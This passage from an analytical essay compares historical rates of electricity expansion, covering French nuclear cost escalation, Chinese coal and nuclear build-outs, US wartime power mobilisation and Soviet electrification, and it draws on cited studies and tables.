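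They answer that countries can now buy finished designs, and that nearly all the largest energy users already have reactors and regulators. The decade since then suggests this isn't enough. At even the slowest of the four rates, the world would have added 560 TWh of nuclear output every year. China has the world's fastest-growing nuclear fleet, and its total nuclear output in 2025 was 488 TWh, according to Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

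### Why France stopped

France stopped building reactors because it had more than it needed. In 1973 the government's advisory commission on nuclear power, PEON, forecast that French electricity demand would reach 400 TWh in 1985 and 750 TWh in 2000. The 1985 forecast implied demand would keep doubling about every ten years. EDF's early projections were even higher, with 100 reactors supplying 1,000 TWh by 2000. Actual demand was 300 TWh in 1985 and 430 TWh in 2000.

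Grubler describes how orders stayed high well after demand had slowed. By the early 1980s EDF's debt was almost twice its annual revenue. President François Mitterrand, who had campaigned in 1981 on pausing new orders, mostly kept the program going, but it soon shrank to about two orders a year. An internal review had concluded that France needed no more reactors to meet demand and should order a few only to preserve its nuclear industry. EDF ordered two more reactors after 1986.

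EDF tried to find uses for the surplus. It exported about 77 TWh a year, a fifth of its nuclear output, and promoted electric heating, which builders put in two thirds of new homes. It also modified its reactors so that they could lower their output when demand fell. This made the grid easier to run, but it meant expensive plants often produced less than they could, which helps explain the 69% capacity factor.

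The French nuclear industry could probably have kept building reactors at its early-1980s pace if there had been enough demand for the electricity. Rising costs are a more serious concern for anyone planning faster growth, because reactors became more expensive for most of the program, even when orders were plentiful.

### Negative learning in France

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) made France the standard example of negative learning. It reports that costs rose, although planners had expected standard designs and larger reactors to reduce them. Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he estimated them from EDF's total construction spending each year, the dates on which work on each reactor started and finished, and a typical pattern of spending over a project. By his estimates, reactors from the 1990s cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as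 those from 1974, after adjusting for inflation.

He blames design changes more than construction itself. EDF wanted bigger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to replace American parts with their own, and the CEA wanted a fully French design, which became the troubled N4. With each change, builders could no longer use some of what they had learned. When orders collapsed, EDF also stretched out the remaining projects to keep its workforce together, which made the projects more expensive.

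In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, published actual construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used them to show that costs rose about 1.5-fold between the first and last reactors. An earlier version, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), found that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the late ones.

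Cumulative French capacity doubled about six times between the first reactor and the last. A 1.5-fold increase in cost therefore corresponds to a learning rate of about −7%, and a 3.5-fold increase corresponds to about −23%.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also tried to separate the causes. This is hard for France because reactors got bigger and took longer to build while EDF was gaining experience, so an ordinary regression can't distinguish these effects. They instead combined the overlapping variables into a few independent indexes and used those. A reactor that was 1% larger cost about 1.3% more. Builders did learn, since costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same type, but EDF kept changing what they had to build.

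Their third result was that reactors with better safety records cost more. Grubler thought safety had played only a small part in the cost increase. The new result doesn't settle the matter, because the study measured safety by unplanned shutdowns and lost output. Newer designs could be more reliable and more expensive even if safety rules didn't raise their cost.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argue that the audit office's figures are too low. They write that it left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs, which would raise the total from €73 billion to €83 billion. That changes the trend only if the missing costs fell mainly on the later reactors, which they don't show. (Grubler was also defending his own estimates.)

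Their complaint about interest is stronger. Most studies use overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction, as if the plant were built in one night. If EDF spent evenly over each project and borrowed at 5% after inflation, interest would add about 14% to the cost of a reactor that took 63 months to build, like the CP0 series, and about 32% to one that took 126 months, like the N4. The 1.5-fold increase in cost would become about 1.7-fold, which is still far below Grubler's estimate.

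France has since had much more trouble building reactors. Construction of a new type of reactor began at Flamanville in 2007, with a schedule of 54 months and a budget of €3.3 billion. The reactor was connected to the grid 17 years later, in December 2024. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) puts the cost at €13.2 billion by EDF's count and €23.7 billion by the audit office's. One reason for the trouble may be that skills had faded, because France had started hardly any reactors since the 1980s. The usual learning formula doesn't account for such a loss.

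### The United States and other countries

American costs rose far more than French ones. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 plants and found a learning rate of −115%, meaning that the cost per watt more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. It then checked whether costs had fallen for any of the four standard designs that had each passed 8 GW. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

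To explain rising American construction costs, one study broke the cost of a common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These are costs such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, rather than the materials, equipment and labor that go into the plant itself. The American government database behind the study lists new safety rules, constant redesign, work that crews had to redo, and low morale as causes.

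The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 added to the cost and construction time of American reactors. Pielke reports that reactors under construction at the time cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. But regulators had already increased the number of guides on acceptable design and construction from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and some of the new rules applied to half-built plants. Koomey and colleagues report that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident.

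The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. The results suggest that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power, because costs rose much less in several countries than in the United States and fell in South Korea. South Korea's first reactor cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and those it started in 1997 cost about $1,700, although later ones cost slightly more.

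Koomey and colleagues replied that the data show the opposite. Costs rose in the modern era in every country in the study except South Korea, whose figures come from the national utility without an independent audit. They also objected to counting the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and 1960s, whose falling costs are weak evidence about plants many times larger. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) accused their critics of mixing up different things, including cost trends and budget overruns.

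Koomey and colleagues seem to be right that reactor costs usually rise. Japan is often presented as a success, but its reactors cost $1,300 to $2,400 per kilowatt in the 1970s and $2,200 to $5,700 from the 1980s on. Still, a single real exception is enough to show that costs don't have to rise, and the French data suggest how a country could avoid the increase. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) compared France with the United States in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* and found that experience reduced costs only when the same firm managed construction of the same model again. South Korea did that for decades, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four vendors.

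### Chinese reactors

China is now the most important test, since it has built more reactors in the past two decades than any other country. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used public sources to collect costs for Chinese plants and found that overnight costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly flat since. By their count, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years, about as fast as France at its best.

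Liu and colleagues mainly credit Chinese suppliers, which gradually replaced foreign ones. China first imported whole reactors, then made the simpler parts itself, and later the parts that matter most for safety. Some Chinese components cost half as much as imports. State-owned companies also had cheap loans, stable rules and a growing market. France replaced foreign parts too, but it changed the reactor design at the same time.

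Savings from replacing imports run out, because a country can replace them only once. Flat costs also don't amount to a positive learning rate. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently verified data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing, so the cost figures need some caution. Construction times are better evidence, because the date a reactor joins the grid is hard to hide.

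China has approved ten or more reactors a year since 2022 and aims to have 110 GW by 2030, according to CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*. To reach that target, it must add 48 GW, or about 40 large reactors, in five years. That would be 9.6 GW a year, more than France added in 1981. At the 90% capacity factor of China's existing reactors, each year's additions would generate about 76 TWh a year.

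However, this program is small for a country of China's size. It would add about 54 kWh per person each year, a sixteenth of the French peak. China uses roughly a third of the world's electricity, so the 76 TWh added each year would be about 0.7% of its supply. To match France's 15%, China would have to connect around 200 GW of reactors in one year, about 20 times what it now plans.

China may not reach even the smaller figure, since it missed its nuclear targets in each of the last three five-year plans. Reactors take five to six years to build, so most of those that could open by 2030 already have approval, and the rest would have to start construction almost immediately.

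## The fastest-growing national electricity systems and China's coal boom

French electricity demand grew by a little under 5% a year during the nuclear build-out. Some countries have expanded their whole electricity supply two to four times as fast for a decade or more.

### The fastest decades on record

To find a sustained growth rate, divide output at the end of a period by output at the start, take the root for the number of years, and subtract one. Soviet power plants generated 5.0 TWh in 1928 and 48.3 TWh in 1940, according to *Электроэнергетика* ("Electric Power"), a chapter of the official Soviet statistical yearbook. Their output therefore grew by

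$$\left(\frac{48.3}{5.0}\right)^{1/12} - 1 = 20.8\%\ \text{a year}$$

The table applies this calculation to other systems. The South Korean figures come from *Korea, Republic of*, a country profile by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. China's generation figure for 2002 comes from Minchener's *Developments in China's coal-fired power sector* (2010), and the 2012 figure comes from China Energy Portal's *2013 detailed electricity statistics*. The Saudi row uses consumption figures reported by Emirates 24/7.

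| System | Period | Size at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928–1940 | 5 TWh | 20.8% | 3.7 years |
| Soviet Union | 1950–1960 | 91 TWh | 12.3% | 6.0 years |
| China | 2002–2012 | 1,654 TWh | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| South Korea | 1980–1990 | 37 TWh | 11.2% | 6.5 years |
| World | 1900–1950 | about 5 TWh | 10.5% | 6.9 years |
| South Korea | 1990–2000 | 108 TWh | 9.5% | 7.7 years |
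| World | 1950–1990 | about 800 TWh | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 2000–2010 | 114 TWh | 6.4% | 11 years |
| World | 1990–2014 | about 10,000 TWh | 2.9% | 24 years |

A few small systems probably grew about as fast as the Soviet one. South Korea in the early 1960s and Saudi Arabia in the early 1970s each generated only a couple of terawatt-hours a year before growing extremely quickly.

The world rows need some explanation. Pinto, Henriques and colleagues (2023), in *The rise and stall of world electricity efficiency*, rebuilt the world total from national yearbooks and found that generation rose nearly 150-fold between 1900 and 1950. They also report that power plants' carbon dioxide emissions rose 380-fold from 1900 to 2017, while emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 5.23 to 0.49 kilograms. Over the whole period, generation must have grown by a factor of

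$$380 \times \frac{5.23}{0.49} \approx 4{,}060$$

or about 27-fold after 1950. It only doubled between 1990 and 2014, so growth before 1990 must have been much faster, at about 6.5% a year. The starting sizes are rough, because they work back from the IEA's figure of 22,200 TWh for world demand in 2017.

About a fifth of the growth in Soviet electricity generation from 1928 to 1940 came from running plants harder rather than from adding capacity. Capacity grew by 15.9% a year, and the average capacity factor rose from 30% to 49%.

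Much of the Soviet growth in the 1920s came from restarting existing plants, so measuring from an earlier year would inflate the Soviet record. Output grew by 33% a year from 1922 to 1932, but it started from a very low level. In 1921, after years of war and revolution, the country generated only a fifth as much electricity as in 1916, despite having slightly more capacity.

### Why small systems grow fastest

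A small system needs very little new equipment to grow by a large percentage. The Soviet Union generated 5 TWh in 1928, less than one large reactor generates in a year today, and 21% growth on that base is about 1 TWh. Increasing the world's supply by 20.8% this year would require another 6,600 TWh, nearly eight times the increase in 2025.

Small countries can also import what they can't make. The Soviet Union bought Western turbines and hired Western engineers for its early projects. South Korea bought reactors from American, Canadian and French companies, and reactors supplied 70% of its growth in generation during the 1980s. It also imported most of its fossil fuel. Its total capacity rose by only 11.6 GW over the decade, or a little over 1 GW a year, which was a small order for the world's turbine factories.

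Growth in poor countries also has the advantage that the uses for the electricity are already known. Around 2005, the average person in China used about 1,700 kWh a year, a fifth of the average in advanced economies, according to Lester and Steinfeld's *The Coal Industry in China (and secondarily India)* (2007). Chinese households and factories could buy appliances and machines that already existed elsewhere.

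The world as a whole has no outside supplier, so if every country tried to grow at South Korea's pace, they would all order from the same turbine factories, which would have to expand at that pace too.

World electricity supply grew by 10.5% a year from 1900 to 1950, which seems to conflict with this argument. But the power industry could then take its steel, copper, coal and workers from a much larger economy that ran on other fuels. Pinto and colleagues put electricity's share of final energy, the energy that people and businesses use, at 0.1% in 1900 and 4% in 1950. Electricity now provides 19%, so even if it replaced every other fuel, it could grow only about fivefold before total energy use had to rise.

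China after 2002 may be the best national test of growth without outside help, because it was too big to import most of what it needed. It was already burning nearly a third of the world's coal. To supply its new plants, it raised coal output from 1.30 billion tonnes in 2000 to 2.23 billion in 2005, or 11.4% a year. Coal took up 45% of China's railway capacity.

### China's shortages and who approved the new plants

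Chinese planners underestimated electricity demand, unlike their French counterparts. Demand fell during the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and the government banned new power plants until 1999, according to Power Magazine's *China Wrestles with Power Shortages*. The economy then recovered quickly, and by 2003 demand had passed pre-crisis forecasts. At the worst point, 26 of China's 34 provinces were short of power.

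China had also had earlier power shortages, which until 1996 left many factories with only two or three days of normal production a week. Electricity generation still rose 3.9-fold from 1978 to 1995, or about 8% a year. A country can have shortages even when generation is growing fast if demand is growing faster.

Much of the construction after 2002 went ahead without central government approval. Lester and Steinfeld, who did fieldwork in China, report that about 110 GW of the 440 GW in place at the start of 2005 had never received it. City governments approved the plants and shielded them from stricter national standards. Companies and local officials also split projects into smaller pieces on paper to avoid needing Beijing's permission. Power Magazine instead says that the central government allowed local governments to decide for themselves. Lester and Steinfeld's account is more convincing,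 because central officials acknowledged that the plants were illegal.

Local governments controlled much of the money as well. The national generating companies provided only about a quarter of the capital for new plants. Much of the rest came from city-owned investment companies and from city branches of state-owned banks, where local officials had a say in appointments. Some factories built their own plants. A clothing manufacturer in Guangdong that couldn't get enough power to expand decided in 2001 to build a 30 MW coal plant, which was running by 2004.

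### How fast China built

Minchener's figures show how quickly construction accelerated. Thermal plants are those that burn fuel, and in China nearly all of them burned coal.

| Year | Capacity at year end | Net addition, all plants | Net addition, thermal plants | Growth in generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 357 GW | 19 GW | – | 11.5% |
| 2003 | 385 GW | 28 GW | – | 15.2% |
| 2004 | 442 GW | 57 GW | 44 GW | 15.2% |
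| 2005 | 508 GW | 66 GW | 54 GW | 12.8% |
| 2006 | 622 GW | 114 GW | 99 GW | 14.5% |
| 2007 | 713 GW | 91 GW | 71 GW | 14.9% |
| 2008 | 793 GW | 80 GW | 47 GW | 5.4% |

In 2006, China increased its total capacity by 22%. Annual net additions had grown sixfold in four years, or 57% a year, although 2002 was probably unusually low because of the ban in the late 1990s. The exact record is uncertain, because World Coal's *Coal-fired power plant installations rise in China* gives a lower peak of 82 GW of coal plants in 2006. Even the lower figure is equivalent to about three large units every two weeks.

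China's thermal plants generated 339 TWh more in 2006 than in 2005, an increase equal to 13.7% of the country's total 2005 electricity supply. This share is close to the 15% from France's best year of reactor connections, and China's system was more than eight times as large. The Chinese increase also added to total supply, whereas much French nuclear power replaced oil. However, it was only about 260 kWh per person, well under half the annual rate Sweden sustained with nuclear power.

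Chinese factories made most of the equipment. They produced 96 GW of coal-fired generating equipment in 2006, and three groups, Dongfang, Harbin and Shanghai Electric, had over 70% of the market. Shanghai Electric's turbine company alone made 36 GW that year, more than any other company in the world.

Foreign companies helped these manufacturers with the hardest parts. China's government wanted efficient plants that Chinese companies could build themselves, so the manufacturers bought licenses and set up joint ventures with firms such as Siemens, Alstom and Mitsubishi. In 2004, for example, Mitsubishi won an order for the main components of twelve large steam turbines, including blades and rotors. Harbin made the surrounding parts and assembled the turbines. China imported designs and some precision parts but expanded its own factories to supply most of the equipment.

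Coal plants were also quick to build. Chinese rules allow 24 months for a 300 MW unit and 26 months for a 600 MW unit, followed by safety tests and a week-long trial run (Ren, Branstetter and colleagues, 2019, *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*). French reactors took at least five years. If China finished 80 to 100 GW a year and each unit took about two years, it had 160 to 200 GW under construction at once. At French construction times, finishing the same capacity each year would have required around 500 GW under construction.

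The plants were also cheap. *Coal-Fired Generation Overcapacity in China* (Kahrl 2016) assumes a capital cost of about 4,000 yuan ($615) per kilowatt. At that price, the coal plants that opened in 2006 would have cost $50 billion to $60 billion, about a seventh of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025 (ignoring inflation). Electricity Forum's *China outpaces U.S. in clean coal plants* reports that China could build an advanced coal plant for two-thirds of what a less efficient one cost in the United States, and attributes this to economies of scale from building many identical plants at once.

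In 2000, official planners expected China to have 600 GW of generating capacity in 2010, a level it passed before the end of 2006. They raised the forecast for 2010 to 769 GW in 2005 and to 840 GW in 2007, but both figures were still too low.

### Overcapacity and falling running hours

By 2008 China had enough power plants, but it soon had shortages again. The price of coal had more than doubled in a few years, while the government held down the price generating companies could charge. Many companies lost money on every kilowatt-hour and shut down units or ran them less, so building more plants would not have solved the problem. In 2011 at least 12 provinces were each short by 2 GW or more, and coastal Zhejiang was short by 19% of its demand.

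Construction slowed but stayed far above what demand required. World Coal reports around 60 GW of new coal plants a year from 2008 to 2011 and 42 GW in 2013. The World Economic Forum's *What's the future of China's coal power plants?* (2015) gives 36 GW for 2013 and 39 GW for 2014, and warns of an investment bubble.

The average thermal plant's capacity factor fell from 67% in 2005 (equivalent to 5,865 hours at full power) to 54% in 2014 (4,739 hours). Coal plants generated slightly less electricity in 2014 than in 2013, according to China Energy Portal's *2014 detailed electricity statistics*, even though China had more of them. Industry and construction had used nearly three quarters of China's electricity, but by then most economic growth was coming from services. Total demand grew by 0.8% in the first ten months of 2015.

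Kahrl measured the surplus by comparing the capacity available at the time of highest demand, *G*, with that peak demand, *P*:

$$\text{reserve margin} = \frac{G - P}{P}$$

In 2014, China had 1,040 to 1,069 GW of dependable capacity and a peak demand of 834 GW, which gave it a reserve margin of 25% to 28%. American grid operators commonly aim for about 15%. Kahrl concluded that China probably needed no more coal plants until at least 2020 to keep its supply reliable.

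Ren and colleagues say companies kept building coal plants because of rules from the shortages of the 1980s, when the government wanted to attract investment. Officials gave every coal plant in a province roughly the same number of running hours and set a price that covered typical costs. A new plant therefore took sales from existing plants and could make a profit even if nobody needed its electricity. One plant's chief executive told the researchers that if his firm didn't invest, other firms would.

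The central government had restrained this tendency by approving projects slowly. In November 2014 it gave the provinces the power to approve projects, which cut the average approval time by more than half. Provinces approved nearly 200 GW of coal plants in 2015, almost a quarter of the existing fleet. Ren and colleagues estimate that local approval made a project about three times as likely to go ahead, and that provinces' interest in supporting their own coal mines added 54 GW. The central government then canceled or suspended up to 90 GW in 2016 and 2017.

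China's coal boom is therefore better evidence of how fast an industry can grow than of how fast it can keep growing. China's factories and construction crews could apparently have built at least 80 GW a year for much longer if the country had needed the electricity. It is unclear whether they could have kept increasing the pace, because demand slowed first.

### Coal in 2025 and 2026

China is building coal plants at close to its old pace again. In 2021, high coal prices led to blackouts and factory shutdowns, and officials responded with a surge of approvals (Changemakr, *China's coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste*). They approved more than 100 GW a year in 2022 and 2023 (S&P Global, *China approves 25 GW of new coal power projects in H1 2025*, 2025). Plants from that wave opened two or three years later, which is about how long construction takes.

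Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025* reports that China added 78 GW of coal capacity in 2025. That is nearly as many gigawatts as World Coal gives for 2006, but it increased the coal fleet by only 6%. Coal generation fell by 1.2%, mainly because China was adding so much wind and solar power. *'Rush' for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026) reports that many coal plants now run at about half their capacity.

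Another 30 GW of coal capacity opened in the first half of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, while only 2.7 GW closed. CREA and GEM (2026), two research groups that track power plants, count a further 274 GW in the pipeline. Coal generation rose by 3.4% in the same six months, but capacity grew faster, so the average plant ran less. CREA's *China wasted enough wind and solar to cover all new power demand* (2026) found that unused wind and solar output exceeded the whole increase in electricity demand. Officials approved only 8.6 GW of new coal plants in those six months, so additions may fall in a few years.

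These coal plants now serve partly as insurance against shortages. New coal capacity was a fairly good guide to growth in China's electricity supply in 2006, but it is a poor one today.

### China and the United States

While American generation stayed flat, China's rose from 2,475 TWh in 2005 to 5,605 TWh in 2014, an average increase of about 350 TWh a year. China added more than two thirds of what the United States generates today in those nine years.

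American electricity generation once grew nearly as fast in percentage terms. According to the data scientist Hannah Ritchie in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, it grew by more than 5% in most years of the 1950s and 1960s, and often by close to 10%. Growth slowed to 3% or 4% in most years of the 1970s and 1980s, and to about 2% in the 1990s.

By that standard, the 2.8% growth of 2025 is modest. But it added about 120 TWh, whereas growth of 8% to 10% in the 1950s and 1960s added about 40 TWh a year. Ritchie points out that the United States had increases of around 100 TWh in several years between the 1970s and 1990s, so the recent ones aren't unprecedented either. Growth of 3.5% a year to 2040, as McKinsey forecasts, would require adding 150 to 250 TWh every year in the 2030s, a pace the United States has never sustained.

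China's electricity system grew at the old post-war rate when it was already as large as the American system is today. It generated 4,987 TWh in 2012, somewhat more than the United States does now, and its output rose by 386 TWh, or 7.7%, in 2013. But China was still industrializing and already had a large supply chain running at that scale. In the United States, 8% growth would add about 41 GW of average demand every year, roughly twice what American AI data centers add during 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario.

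## Electricity in wartime and under state mobilization

Electricity use in the United States grew quickly during the Second World War, but no faster than in several periods of peace, and more than half of the extra power came from running existing plants harder. The American case is the best-documented test of whether a war-style effort would expand electricity supply faster than any peacetime boom. People often assume it would, because a government at war can decide what factories make and keep them open all night.

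The table combines consumption figures from the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* with utilities' capacity additions from Schell's December 1942 report, *The Electric Utilities and the War*.

| Year | Electricity used | Growth | Used by industry | New utility capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 163 TWh | 13.6% | 79 TWh | – |
| 1940 | 182 TWh | 11.5% | 92 TWh | – |
| 1941 | 210 TWh | 15.8% | 114 TWh | 2.5 GW |
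| 1942 | 235 TWh | 11.9% | 134 TWh | 3.7 GW (planned) |
| 1943 | 270 TWh | 14.8% | 156 TWh | 2.7 GW (planned) |
| 1944 | 284 TWh | 5.0% | 156 TWh | 1.4 GW (planned) |
| 1945 | 275 TWh | −3.1% | 146 TWh | – |

US electricity use grew by 11.7% a year from 1939 to 1944. This was very fast for a system of its size, though slightly slower than the 11.9% a year from 1907 to 1912, when the base was much smaller. The fastest year in the table is 1941, although the United States didn't enter the war until that December, and growth that year was still below the 16.7% of 1923. In the peacetime boom from 1946 to 1951, growth averaged only 9.9% a year but added 166 TWh, compared with 121 TWh from 1939 to 1944.

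### New plants and harder running

The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the agency that directed American industry, puts generation at 231 TWh in 1944, slightly more than 100 TWh above 1939. (The Census total is higher, probably because it includes factories that generated their own power.) Utilities had about 40 GW of capacity in 1939, and the additions in the table would have brought them to roughly 50 GW by the end of 1944. Generation therefore grew by a factor of

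$$\frac{231}{130} \approx 1.78 \approx 1.25 \times 1.42$$

where 1.25 is the growth in capacity and 1.42 is the growth in output per unit of capacity. The average capacity factor rose from about 37% to 53%, which accounts for about three fifths of the growth. In the Soviet Union between 1928 and 1940, it was only about a fifth.

American utilities could do this because the Depression had left them with a lot of spare capacity. Schell reports that peak demand rose by 3.25 GW in 1941, more than the capacity utilities added, and that they still had over 9 GW in reserve. Factories then ran through the night and the summer, when power plants would otherwise have been idle. The government also kept clocks an hour ahead all year, which lowered the evening peak. The War Production Board estimated that returning to standard time would require another gigawatt of generating capacity.

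Utilities produced some of this output by putting off repairs until later years. They normally repaired their equipment in summer, when demand was low, but during the war demand no longer fell in summer. In 1944 the Board approved new plants mainly so that utilities could take worn-out equipment offline and fix it.

Canada had less idle capacity than the United States. Statistics Canada's *Summary Statistics of Central Electric Stations, 1932-47* gives 7.6 million horsepower of capacity (5.7 GW) and 28.3 TWh of output in 1939, a capacity factor of 57%. In 1944 Canada had 9.7 million horsepower and generated 40.6 TWh. New capacity accounted for about two thirds of this growth, and output rose by only 7.5% a year. The comparison suggests that the United States owed much of its faster growth to the plants it had left idle in the 1930s.

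### The big dams

The dams best known for powering the war effort were mostly begun during the Depression. Work on Grand Coulee Dam, in Washington State, began in the summer of 1933, and it first produced power in 1941. When the war came, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Grand Coulee Dam "The Power of Water"*, the builders put irrigation work on hold and rushed to install generators to power the aluminum plants.

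Bonneville Dam, also on the Columbia River, opened in 1938 without enough customers. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, Congress questioned Bonneville's managers about low revenues, which made aluminum companies attractive buyers even though smelters used a lot of power and employed few people. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 20,000 kilowatt-hours. Nationwide, makers of primary metals, including aluminum, used 18 TWh in 1939 and 45 TWh in 1943.

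Power from the Columbia also supplied Hanford, which made plutonium for the atomic bomb. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency. According to the Census Bureau, nuclear energy sites used 1.2 TWh in 1944 and 3.1 TWh in 1945. Use in 1945 averaged about 350 megawatts, or 1% of American electricity.

President Harry Truman claimed in 1948 that it would have been almost impossible to win the war without Grand Coulee. Smithsonian Magazine cites the historian Paul Pitzer's reply that the government could have diverted power from civilians instead. The national figures support Pitzer, since homes and businesses used 64 TWh in 1944, 50% more than the primary metals industry did. But most of that power was far from the Columbia, so the government would probably have had to build the smelters elsewhere.

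The TVA started new dams during the war. TVA's *The 1940s* reports that in early 1942 it had 12 hydroelectric projects and a steam plant in design or construction, with 28,000 people working on them. It built one of them, Douglas Dam in Tennessee, in a little over a year by reusing designs and equipment from a dam it had just finished nearby. So mobilization could shorten the construction of a medium-sized dam when the plans and crews were ready. By contrast, Grand Coulee, one of the largest concrete structures in the world, took eight years to produce its first power.

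### How the War Production Board rationed power equipment

In a 1938 survey, the US Federal Power Commission and the War Department warned of "widespread and critical shortages" if war came and estimated that war production would raise demand by 5 GW (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, *Powering the Fight*, 2026). The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, gained the authority to finance new plants. Utilities planned to add 3.1 GW in 1941 but fell 0.6 GW short, partly because turbine makers were busy with other orders.

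After the United States entered World War II, the War Production Board held back many civilian power projects because they needed steel, copper and turbines that the military also wanted, and most wouldn't have opened for years. Cohn (2020) finds in *Historical Cases for Contemporary Electricity Decisions* that attention shifted almost entirely from building new plants to connecting existing ones, which was quicker.

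War industries were expected to add about 1 GW of demand in the Pacific Southwest, where utilities had 715 MW of new plants on order. In 1942 the utilities agreed to defer those plants and run all their existing ones as a single system. Electricity sales in Arizona, California and Nevada nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, while capacity grew by only 25% (Kroneberg 1945). Engineers also raised the capacity of transformers by 25% to 33% by blowing air over them, and moved lightly used transformers to busier places.

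Shared grids helped elsewhere too. Days after Congress declared war, 11 utilities in the south-central United States agreed to pool their power for an aluminum plant in Arkansas that needed 120 megawatts, more than the state's entire capacity. Emanuel and colleagues report that the utilities expected to free up 200 megawatts just by building lines between their systems. In the First World War, by contrast, factories near Niagara Falls had cut production for lack of power, even though the War Department later concluded that generating capacity should have been enough to meet demand.

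Rationing covered even small items. The Board limited utilities' stocks of major materials to 60% of their December 1940 value. One Californian utility built a substation on wooden poles, cutting the steel needed from about 20,000 pounds to a few hundred. For another, the Board suggested replacing copper conductors with iron pipe, but that would have taken 21 four-inch pipes, so engineers used some salvaged copper tubing instead. The Board still allowed some civilian work, and utilities connected about 125,000 farms in 1944, with priority for dairy farms and other food producers.

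The Board probably did not hold back too much. It reported no important shortage of electricity in 1944, and J. A. Krug, one of its power officials, said he knew of no plant that had been delayed for lack of power. Both had an interest in saying so, but the growth in industrial use makes a serious national shortage unlikely.

### Aircraft engines and ship turbines

Other industries grew much faster than electricity. American factories made more than 259,000 aircraft engines in 1944, almost 400% more than in 1941, or growth of about 70% a year. Between 1939 and 1944, total industrial output rose 2.2-fold, while the output of utilities rose 1.6-fold (Carter, *Index of industrial production-all utilities*).

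Part of the difference is that an engine factory that doubles its workforce and machines can make twice as many engines the next year, whereas electricity comes from plants built over several decades. A single year's new plants are a small part of the total. In 1941 utilities added 2.5 GW to about 40 GW, or 6%. If equipment makers had doubled their deliveries to 5 GW, capacity would still have grown by only about 12%.

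The other reason is that the military had priority. In 1944 American factories made 1,636 ship turbines with a combined 18 million horsepower, or about 13 GW. That was more than all the capacity utilities added during the war. The ship turbines averaged about 8 MW, much less than those in new power plants, but the largest was about 40 MW. A government that put electricity first could probably have used much of this industry to build power plants. American wartime growth is therefore a poor measure of how fast the country could have expanded its power supply.

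Priority did less to shorten the time needed to build each large turbine. Late in 1942, the U.S. government requisitioned two 42.5-megawatt turbines from a power station in Long Beach, California, and sent them to an ally, probably the Soviet Union, that had lost a large power development. According to Kroneberg, officials took working machines because the ally couldn't wait for new ones.

Long Beach got a replacement in record time, about ten months after the removal began. But engineers adapted an 80-megawatt turbine that the manufacturer had already started making for a Midwestern utility, whose expansion had been canceled. They assembled most of the auxiliary equipment from leftovers, secondhand parts and half-finished parts for other canceled projects. Government priority had almost eliminated the queue time (the wait before work starts on an order), but the build time (the time needed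 to make the machine) was still long enough that the engineers looked for a turbine already under construction.

### Soviet electrification

The Soviet Union made electricity a national priority. In 1920 a state commission, GOELRO, planned 30 regional power stations with a total capacity of 1.75 GW, to be built over 10 to 15 years. The country reached that capacity around 1931. The five-year plans, which started in 1928, set more ambitious targets but fell short of them. The first called for 22 TWh in 1932, its final year, but output was only 13.5 TWh. The second called for 38 TWh in 1937, and output reached about 36 TWh.

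Large dams took years to build even when the state directed labor and materials. The Soviet Union began its dam on the Dnieper River in 1927, with American help, and the dam produced its first power in 1932.

Soviet troops blew up part of the dam as they retreated from the German invasion in 1941. The war destroyed or disabled about 5 GW of the country's 11 GW of capacity, and generation fell from 48 TWh in 1940 to 29 TWh in 1942. Before the Germans arrived, crews took apart some turbines and generators and moved them east, especially to the Urals, where generation roughly doubled during the war. By 1945 national output had recovered to 43 TWh.

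Output then more than doubled to 91 TWh in 1950, growing 16% a year from 1945 but only 6.6% a year from 1940. The lower figure is a better guide to how fast the system was expanding, because much of the growth after 1945 came from repairing war damage.

These are official figures, but electricity is one of the more reliable Soviet statistics. Officials measured it in kilowatt-hours, so they couldn't inflate it by choosing favorable prices, as they could with the value of industrial output. They could also check it against the fuel plants burned. Border changes are a bigger problem for some periods. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states and other territory in 1939 and 1940, which makes its prewar growth look slightly faster than it was.

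By the 1950s most of the repairs were done, so that decade's 12.3% annual growth is easier to compare with growth in other countries. It was only slightly faster than China's growth after 2002, which started from a system 18 times as large and relied heavily on plants that the central government hadn't approved.

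## Solar and wind power in China since 2010

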